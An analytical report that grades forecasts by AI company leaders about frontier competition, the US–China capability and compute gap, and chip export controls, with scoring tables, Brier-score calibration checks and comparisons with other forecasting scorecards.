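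OpenAI had the opposite experience in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra five points more than its predecessor, but found no improvement in coding. OpenAI's annualised revenue had stopped growing, and Forlini reports that the model's poor reception was partly to blame. One early tester recommended Claude Opus 5.5 over Astra for programming, although the index ranked Opus 5.5 lower. Businesses pay a great deal for coding, so a model can improve its overall score and still disappoint the customers who spend most. Arena has a similar weakness as a guide to revenue, because its voters mostly don't pay for the answers they judge.

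### Few developers and no lasting leader

The number of companies at the frontier depends mainly on the cost of training each generation of models. How long one company stays ahead depends on whether leading in one generation helps it lead in the next.

Counting the companies that can still compete does not show how likely the leader is to stay ahead. Suppose only three companies can afford to take part, and the current leader has a probability *p* of also producing the next leading model. It then leads for 1/(1 − *p*) rounds on average. If leading brings no advantage, *p* is one-third and the average is 1.5 rounds. If *p* is 0.9, the average is ten rounds, with the same number of companies.

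A leader can spend its extra revenue on computing power and use its own models to speed up research, and both raise *p*. Staff who change employers, published results and customers who can leave all lower it. Frequent releases shorten each round. Google released four models in seven weeks, so first place may partly reflect who released a model most recently.

Several forecasters confused these two questions. Musk did so in January 2018, when he predicted that everyone except Google would become irrelevant. The bolder reading of Anthropic's deck comes close to the same mistake, because the cost of training a model can keep newcomers out without protecting one rich company from another. Sernau made the reverse error when he reasoned that, because the leaders could not keep secrets, volunteers with cheap models would beat them.

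Altman did better because he predicted separately that few companies could afford the frontier and that OpenAI's own lead would shrink. Amodei also separated these two issues in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He expected a small number of suppliers and no monopoly, as in cloud computing, where high costs keep newcomers out but three or four large companies compete. He thought AI models would differ from one another more than cloud services do. This forecast is more careful than the one in his company's deck three years earlier. It fits the evidence from 2026 well but is too recent and open-ended to score.

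Predictions that only a handful of developers would remain also need qualifying, because many companies have fallen out of contention for first place but are still in business. Some of them sell cheaper models that are good enough for most work. In September 2026, before Google's return, Artificial Analysis found that only three developers had models scoring above 47, but its November comparison charts include 16 developers.

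| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Anthropic | Makers of the best 2025/26 models will be too far ahead to catch | 2027 onwards | No outsider has caught up yet; the lead still changes hands | Not yet due |
| May 2023 | Altman | Few companies will be able to build frontier models | None | Three or four near the top in late 2026 | Borne out |
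| June 2023 | Altman | Three engineers with $10 million cannot compete with OpenAI on foundation models | None | No such team has | Borne out |
| 2023 | Jassy | The AI race is far from settled | None | Leaders in rankings and revenue have both changed | Borne out |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | Llama becomes the industry's most advanced model | 2025 | Llama never led | Wrong |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | Open models win as Linux did | None | Closed models still lead | Cannot be scored |
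| July 2024 | Musk | xAI has the most powerful AI by every metric | Dec 2024 | Grok 3 led Arena in February 2025 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Winter 2024–25 | Nadella | Models are becoming interchangeable | None | Customers switch, but costs differ more than 13-fold | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | OpenAI will have less of a lead than before | None | No consistent lead in late 2026 | Borne out |
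| Feb 2025 | Nadella | Open models stop a closed one from taking the whole market | None | No single winner, but the cause is unclear | Cannot be scored |
| Aug 2025 | Musk | xAI soon far ahead of all but Google, then ahead of Google | "Soon" | Behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Wrong |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei | A few suppliers and no monopoly | None | True so far | Cannot be scored |

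## Forecasts about China's progress

American executives have disagreed widely about how far Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are behind the leading developers, and some have contradicted themselves. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. Six months later he said the United States was falling behind. Grading such claims requires measuring the gap, and in July 2026 one analyst's estimates ranged from six weeks to eleven months, depending on the method.

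### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score and count how many months earlier an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14.

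Epoch AI combines tests of unequal difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a simple version. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and gave it 800 points on a rescaled version of *θ*, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

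In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that result and CAISI's. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and the two tied at 96% on a mathematics contest. V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract-reasoning questions withheld from the public, and 44% to 78% on an unpublished programming test. The gap looks wider when developers cannot train on the questions beforehand, as it also does on Artificial Analysis' new index. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to lead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

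Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking of models on building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, put K3 about six weeks behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' index but about five months behind on Epoch AI's, which adjusts for each test's difficulty.

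K3 was also clearly weaker at hacking. In a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The British institute had separately estimated that open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek were four to seven months behind in narrower hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with both companies, quotes that estimate in *Import AI 465*.

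All these figures measure past lags. Someone in a race may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which takes longer if the leader is speeding up. scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, eight to nine months after its release. The projection based on the overall trend for Chinese models was 11 months. Such projections assume that past rates of progress continue.

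The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a developer releases a model, which is when headlines usually appear. Suppose a new model is five months behind at release and the developer's next one arrives six months later. The lag grows by a month each month, so it reaches 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. With a year between releases, it would peak at 17 months and average 11.

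Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated China's AI gap with the US at 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% that March and called it "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

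The size of a 3% gap depends on the scale. The best models of mid-2026 scored about 160 on Epoch AI's index, so a 3% gap is roughly five points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year, so a five-point gain takes about four months. On Arena's scale, a 3% gap is about 45 points, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time.

The gap between the United States and China is by far the largest in compute. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba said American compute may exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, according to ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liang Wenfeng later told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. OpenAI had about 85 times as much compute at the end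 of 2025.

A company with so little compute can stay within months of the leaders partly because it copies methods that others spent money to discover. It can also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation), though outsiders do not know how much Chinese developers gain from this. Compute still limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which test scores do not measure.

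| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | About 5 months |
| Projected time to match Claude Mythos Preview | July 2026 | 8.5 to 11 months |
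| China Daily's percentage | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Compute, OpenAI against DeepSeek | 2025–26 | About 85 times |

The grades below rely mainly on Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months, because it covers several years with a single method.

### Schmidt's reversals

In November 2017, Schmidt, then chairman of Alphabet, predicted that America's lead would continue "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). America still leads nine years later, although Chinese companies narrowed the gap quickly after 2022.

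Eric Schmidt's May 2024 estimate of the US lead over China was too high. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he said the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his world. Even two years is well above the widest gap on Epoch AI's index and more than three times the average.

That November he told a forum at Harvard that America was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He made a milder claim in another Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind, because it had just produced models that had "caught up or they're very close behind". The milder claim was roughly right, but the Harvard claim was wrong because no Chinese model was ahead. He seems to have overcorrected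 after China's progress surprised him.

Schmidt invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, according to a profile on this.kiji.is, and he chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. TIME reports that he wants an "Apollo program" for AI to beat China. Either of his 2024 estimates could support his case for the program, because he could argue that it is needed to protect a large lead or to regain a lost one.

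### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

Many Americans revised their view of China only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3, the model R1 was built on, was close to American models seven to ten months older. He measured the gap by training date. By release date, V3 came six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared it with. His estimate fits both Epoch AI's average and CAISI's later result for V4, so it counts as accurate.

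Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's R1 essentially replicated o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, with similar results. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek needed about four months. This is strong evidence that a Chinese company could quickly reproduce a method once an American company had shown it worked, but much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek could have found the method first.

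It was also weak evidence about DeepSeek's own future. By November 2025 the most capable Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to CAISI. DeepSeek regained the lead among Chinese developers with V4 in April 2026.

Amodei explained R1's success partly by timing. He said that training models to reason was new and still cheap, so several companies could do it well for now, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. It was still true eighteen months later, when Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just led a ranking of models that write software on their own. Amodei could reply that neither matched the leaders on the hardest tests, but he had predicted that fewer companies would be able to build good reasoning models, and the number has grown. Anthropic stood to gain if investors believed his forecast, as it had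 with its 2023 pitch deck.

Altman and Hassabis made vaguer forecasts. In May 2025 Altman told a US Senate committee that it was hard to say how far ahead America was, but that it was "not a huge amount of time", while asking for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. Hassabis told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were maybe only "a matter of months" behind. Both remarks fit the evidence, but Altman gave no number and Hassabis hedged too much for his estimate to be graded. Their companies compete with Chinese developers, so both had some reason to play down the threat when speaking to customers and to play it up in Washington.

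### Huang on who will win

On 5 November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might introduce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidised energy for companies using Chinese chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win.

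Neither statement can be scored, because Huang did not define winning or say when it would happen, and "nanoseconds" was a figure of speech. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in chips.

All three statements suit Nvidia's interest in selling chips. If China is a close competitor, Washington has a reason to relax the rules that hold American companies back, and if Chinese chips are far behind, customers have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's. Huang also wanted America to win over "developers worldwide". Windows Central noted in *China is going to win the AI race* that this would help Nvidia sell to almost anyone.

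### Forecasts by Chinese leaders

In July 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, Liang told the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that the advantages companies gained from keeping their models closed were "temporary" and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He was right about OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek's R1 matched within six months. If he meant that the leading companies would lose their place, he has not been right so far, because they released better models while others copied the old ones. His forecast is graded here as the narrower claim that others would catch up with existing models, because he was answering a question about whether rivals would copy DeepSeek's published designs.

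Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the leading developers, twice as much because their model designs and training were less efficient and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. He said that two or three of the six other Chinese start-ups building large models might survive. DeepSeek gave its models away and was not looking for investors, so he had less to gain from optimism than most of the speakers here.

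Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, said in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. Baidu was then selling access to its own closed model, Ernie. Li was wrong, because the gap narrowed. The open models of mid-2024 had taken 16 months to match GPT-4, but Epoch AI found that the best open models of early 2026 trailed closed ones by four months on average. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would make its next Ernie models open, and it did so that June.

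The only numerical probability came from Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, the moderator asked for the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. ChinaTalk translates Lin's answer as 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reports the answer as "Below 20 percent". Bloomberg's version, quoted by Business Today (2026), covers only the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs.

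If Lin said 20%, his Brier score will be 0.04 if no Chinese company leads and 0.64 if one does. "Below 20%" cannot be scored because it is not a single number. A Chinese company could also take the lead through cheaper production rather than a breakthrough, and that would not count against him under Bloomberg's version of the forecast.

Lin's explanation was that American laboratories put much of their compute into research on future models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. He called it a "dangerous question" for an event where speakers were supposed to be encouraging. But the moderator closed by appealing for more money and compute for Chinese AI, and a speaker who stresses the shortage helps that appeal.

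Others on the panel disagreed. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent who had worked at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high" if China could solve problems such as making its own advanced chips. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap might still be widening because Americans kept their best models closed. Most measures showed the gap narrowing over the next six months, although none could include unreleased models.

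Liang made further forecasts at his 2026 investor meeting, according to a translated transcript that The Low Down published and he has not confirmed. He expected three or four Chinese developers to remain in serious competition, and thought China would largely overcome its shortage of high-quality training data within a year. By then he was raising 50 billion yuan, 40% of it his own money. He still expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, although saying so was unlikely to help him raise money.

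### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Forecasts about the restrictions' effect depend on how well officials enforce them and whether Chinese companies can use chips in other countries.

In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and America would have such AI. If it could not, only America and its allies would, at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them. This forecast is not yet due, and it cannot be scored if such AI has not arrived by the end of 2027. Anthropic stood to gain from the controls, which weaken its Chinese competitors and reduce the number of companies bidding for scarce chips.

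Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson from R1, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Liang's 2024 interview supports Amodei's view more than Brookings'. He said DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Still, a shortage can both teach engineers to be efficient and slow them down, and nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited chips.

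Amodei's simpler forecasts about chips have held up well. He said several American companies would "definitely" have millions of them, and the five largest owners now average more than two million H100-equivalents each, judging by their share of the world total. He also expected export controls to greatly widen the gap between American and Chinese computing clusters. He had guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the big American companies, based on a report that it had 50,000 chips. Liang's figure of 20,000 H100-equivalents, many of them added recently, suggests that DeepSeek was further behind than that even then. The gap has grown since, though American spending explains much of that.

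He also predicted that China's own chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". AI chips need fast memory to keep them supplied with data, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the gap in computing per gigabyte to grow to nine times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

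Huawei's leaders were more optimistic. In 2025 Xu Zhijun, its rotating chairman, promised new chips up to late 2028, with performance doubling nearly every year, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*. That November its founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power, Caixin Global (2025) reported. There was still a shortage a year later, but he had not said when the oversupply would come. Huawei gains if customers believe that its chips will soon be good enough and that American controls do not matter.

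Amodei's essay covered smuggled chips, chips shipped before a ban and weaker chips that were still legal. It did not discuss renting computing power, which became an important way around the controls. Moonshot trains on rented computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

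Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but now may not release it until after the end of the year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months, which would still be within the range of recent years.

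These expectations come from unnamed people, and a Chinese developer has reasons to blame Washington for a delay, either to excuse it to investors or to ask Beijing for help. Even if the delays happen, it will be unclear how much the rule contributed, because American developers cracked down on distillation at about the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. Officials may also grant licences, in which case Moonshot's condition would not hold.

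Huang argued that export controls would backfire because Chinese developers who could not use Nvidia's chips would build on a rival system, and America would eventually lose its lead, according to Reuters' *China Will Win AI Race Says Jensen Huang* (2025). Nvidia would earn billions from the sales he wanted Washington to allow. His forecast has no date, so it could still come true long after the controls had slowed China down.

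The forecasts about Chinese progress are as follows.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt | US lead lasts five years, then China catches up very quickly | After 2022 | US still months ahead in 2026 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Apr 2024 | Li | Open models fall further behind closed ones | None | Gap shrank to about four months | Wrong |
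| May 2024 | Schmidt | US is two or three years ahead | None | Four to 14 months since 2023 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| July 2024 | Liang | Closed models give only a temporary advantage | None | R1 matched o1 in about four months | Borne out |
| July 2024 | Liang | Two or three of six other start-ups may survive | None | "May" is too weak | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt | US is falling behind China | None | American models stayed ahead | Wrong |
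| Jan 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek is close to US models 7–10 months older | None | Average gap of seven months | Borne out |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Several companies will soon no longer be able to build good reasoning models | "Rapidly" | More companies can | Wrong |
| May 2025 | Altman | US is not far ahead | None | No number given | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2025 | Huang | China will win the AI race | None | "Win" undefined | Cannot be scored |
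| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | China is maybe months behind | None | "Maybe" is too weak | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2026 | Lin | 20% chance, or less, that a Chinese company leads | 2029–31 | – | Not yet due |
| Jan 2026 | Yao | High chance that a Chinese company leads | 2029–31 | – | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Liang | Three or four Chinese developers remain in serious competition | None | No date given | Cannot be scored |
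| 2026 | Liang | China largely solves its training-data shortage | 2027 | – | Not yet due |

Forecasts about chips and export controls have a separate table, because their outcomes depend partly on government decisions.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Several US companies have millions of chips | 2027 | Reached by 2026 | Borne out |
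| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Gap between US and Chinese clusters grows greatly | None | OpenAI has about 85 times DeepSeek's compute | Borne out |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Chinese chips will not compete soon | "Any time soon" | Nvidia's output about 200 times Huawei's | Borne out |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Without millions of chips, China lacks the most powerful AI | 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Xu | Huawei nearly doubles chip performance every year | 2028 | – | Not yet due |
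| Nov 2025 | Ren | Computing power will be in oversupply | None | Shortage a year later, but no date given | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2025 | Huang | Keeping Nvidia out of China costs the US its lead | None | No date given | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2026 | Moonshot (reported) | Releases take twice as long without overseas computing | 2027 | – | Not yet due |

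## The forecasts counted together and compared with other forecasters

The tables in the preceding sections contain 109 forecasts. The counts below exclude five by Luke Sernau, the Google engineer who wrote the memo on open models, because he was not a leader. Events have settled 57 of the other 104: 23 came true, 21 were right in direction but wrong in size or date, and 13 were wrong. Another 19 are not yet due, and the remaining 28 cannot be scored.

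AI leaders got 40% of their gradable forecasts right, or 59% if forecasts that were right only in direction count as half right. Including Sernau's forecasts would lower these figures to 39% and 56%.

The sample is small and not random. Musk and OpenAI published the emails that helped them in court, newspapers print leaked projections when the numbers are startling, and people keep quoting a confident claim after it fails badly. The sample therefore over-represents famous failures. Looking for successes only partly corrects this, because hardly anyone quotes a dull forecast that came true.

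Many of the forecasts also overlap. Sutskever made five of the 57 in a single email, and three more are OpenAI's successive estimates of its cash burn in 2026. If all 57 were independent and randomly chosen, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 13 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider, but nobody can calculate by how much.

Three of the 104 forecasts included a numerical probability. Musk's two cannot be scored and Lin's is not yet due, so no Brier score can be calculated from the speakers' own probabilities.

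### Subject, setting and wording

In the table below, "capital" covers money, computing power and the demand for it. Forecasts about rivals concern how far ahead or behind a particular company or country is, and forecasts about market structure concern how many companies can compete and how similar their products are. A few forecasts, such as Sutskever's about robots, were about the technology itself. The table classifies settings by where the speaker made the forecast, so Amodei's interview remark about overtaking OpenAI's revenue counts as public, and Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck counts as an investor document.

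| Group | Graded | Borne out | Right in direction | Wrong | Share borne out | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 31 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 39% | 60% |
| Rivals | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 47% | 60% |
| Market structure | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Technology | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17% | 42% |
| Private messages | 14 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 29% | 50% |
| Investor documents | 16 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 31% | 56% |
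| Public statements | 27 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 52% | 65% |
| Flat claims | 30 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 50% | 63% |
| Hedged claims | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 27% | 50% |

The differences between subjects are too small to mean much. Market structure has the best rate, but it includes only five forecasts, one of which was Altman's easy prediction about three engineers with $10 million.

Public statements did best, which is more surprising because people have less reason to exaggerate in private. Deadlines explain most of this result. Of the 33 graded forecasts with a firm date, nine (27%) came true, compared with 14 of the 24 without one (58%). A forecast without a date can have longer to come true before it is graded. Two-thirds of the graded public statements had no firm date, while every investor projection had one.

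Among dated forecasts alone, public statements still have the highest share correct, with four of nine, compared with five of 16 in investor documents and none of eight in private messages. This does not show that leaders are more accurate when they speak in public, because the private forecasts were harder. All eight date from 2017 and 2018, and most were about events at least three years away.

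All six of Altman's gradable forecasts came true, compared with six of Amodei's nine and none of Musk's four. However, only one of Altman's six had a firm date, and ten more of his forecasts have no grade. The projections that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors were less accurate than their chief executives' own remarks. Three of OpenAI's nine projections were correct, as were two of Anthropic's seven. Altman and Amodei ran the companies that produced these projections, so their personal scores overstate their accuracy.

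If the forecasters were well calibrated, nearly all their flat claims, meaning those without a qualifying word such as "probably", "should" or "expect", would have come true, but half did. A smaller share of the hedged claims came true, although "probably" means better than even odds. There were only 11 hedged claims, four of them from the same list by Sutskever, so their lower share could easily be chance. The 16 investor projections are in neither group because they are spreadsheet figures, with no wording to indicate confidence.

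### The size and direction of the errors

Fifteen of the forecasts gave a single sum of money that can now be compared with a result or a late estimate. Four were within a factor of 1.25 of that result or estimate, eight were too low and three were too high. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.1.

The forecasts that were too low were all about company revenue or cash burn. Two of the three that were too high were Musk's $1 billion pledge to OpenAI and Amodei's figure for the cost of models in training. Sutskever's forecast of hardware speed does not fit on the same scale, but it was too high by a factor of at least a thousand. Leaders tended to overestimate the performance of a single chip or the cost of a single training run, and to underestimate the industry's total spending.

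The forecasts also became much less accurate the further ahead they looked. Thirteen of the 15 sums were projections of revenue or cash burn. The seven made during the year they covered missed by a median factor of 1.4, and the six made for a later year missed by a median factor of 3.3. A company in this industry should therefore expect a two-year budget to be wrong by a multiple.

### Turning words into probabilities

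The grades are based on the literal wording of the forecasts. Converting the whole group of forecasts into percentages is a useful check, as long as readers don't mistake those percentages for odds the speakers gave.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to choose from a fixed set of terms for probability. According to *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain", the highest term, means 95% to 99%. Decades earlier, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. He then proposed, in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, that "probable" should mean about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%.

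The calculation below treats the 30 flat claims as "almost certain" and the 11 hedged ones as "likely" or "probable". The directive gives a range for each term, and the calculation uses the midpoint.

| Conversion | Flat claims | Hedged claims | Brier score, literal | Brier score if right in direction counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | 97% | 67.5% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Kent | 93% | 75% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
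| Saying 50% every time | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If their forecasts are read literally, the leaders did much worse than someone who said 50% every time. They did slightly better than such a person if forecasts that were right in direction also count as true. The choice of scale for converting their words into probabilities makes almost no difference.

The literal reading is the fairer test of calibration, because someone who gives a date or an amount is claiming to know it. A forecast that comes true eventually is little help to an investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre this year or in five years. But the leaders were overconfident even on the generous reading. On that reading, 77% of their flat claims were true, well short of the 93% or 97% that the wording implied. A forecaster who had said 76% every time would have scored 0.18.

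Neither scale was built for chief executives, who may say "will" out of habit. Adam Kucharski ran a large quiz on such phrases and reports the results in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen", but people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. Listeners agree about the ends of the scale but not about the middle. Flat claims are therefore safer to convert into numbers, and they also count most heavily against the leaders here.

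### Other scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 69 have come due, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The second figure is close to the AI leaders' 59%, but the two sets of forecasts are too different for the comparison to mean much. The review's predictions all had a deadline of about a year, and many were of unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Its authors grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for every verdict. The leaders' forecasts include both easy claims with no deadline and projections three years ahead.

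Forecasters who answered different questions cannot be ranked by hit rate, because hit rates depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. Suppose one person predicts ten events that each had a 10% chance, judging by past experience, and four happen. Another predicts ten that each had a 95% chance, and nine happen. The second has the higher hit rate, 90% against 40%, but did no better than expected from past experience, while the first had four times as many hits as expected.

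A skill score, 1 − *B*/*B*₀, allows a fairer comparison of forecasters who state probabilities. *B* is the forecaster's average Brier score, and *B*₀ is the score from giving each event its historical frequency, or base rate. A score above zero means the forecasts were more accurate than the base rates. But most of AI leaders' claims have no base rate. Nobody knows how often a country with the second-best technology industry overtakes the first within five years, because the cases are too few and too different from one another.

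The review's errors resemble the leaders' errors in kind. By its own account, its misses were mostly about timing and only occasionally about direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the US–China trade dispute within a year, but this took until 2022. It also picked the right trend but the wrong company, as Zuckerberg did when he expected an open model to reach the frontier and assumed it would be Meta's. Among the predictions published up to 2024, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% with half credit, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% for investment.

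On the forum LessWrong, the writer jessicata collects AI predictions each year and judges the ones that have come due. Of 11 predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false, which is 14% correct if the partly correct one gets half credit. Jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. One of the nine was Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Readers objected that he might have meant lines of code, but disagreed about whether that would have made the prediction correct. Only one of the 11 came with a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. That did not happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36.

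The 14% score shows that striking claims about the next few months usually fail. It does not show that leaders of AI companies are four times as accurate as the people on that list, which itself includes several leaders of AI companies.

Some collections include only failed forecasts, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people since 1950, including six by Musk. All but two were too optimistic, while most of the money forecasts were too low. These results are compatible because a list of missed deadlines excludes events that arrived early, such as data-centre spending nearly reaching Huang's forecast of $1 trillion a year two years ahead of time. Such lists therefore make AI leaders' forecasts look more consistently over-optimistic than they are.

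### What trained forecasters expected

The obvious alternative to an executive is someone with no company to promote. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 169 people for a tournament. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*

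Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, nearly as bad as the score of 1 that a forecast of 0% would have received.

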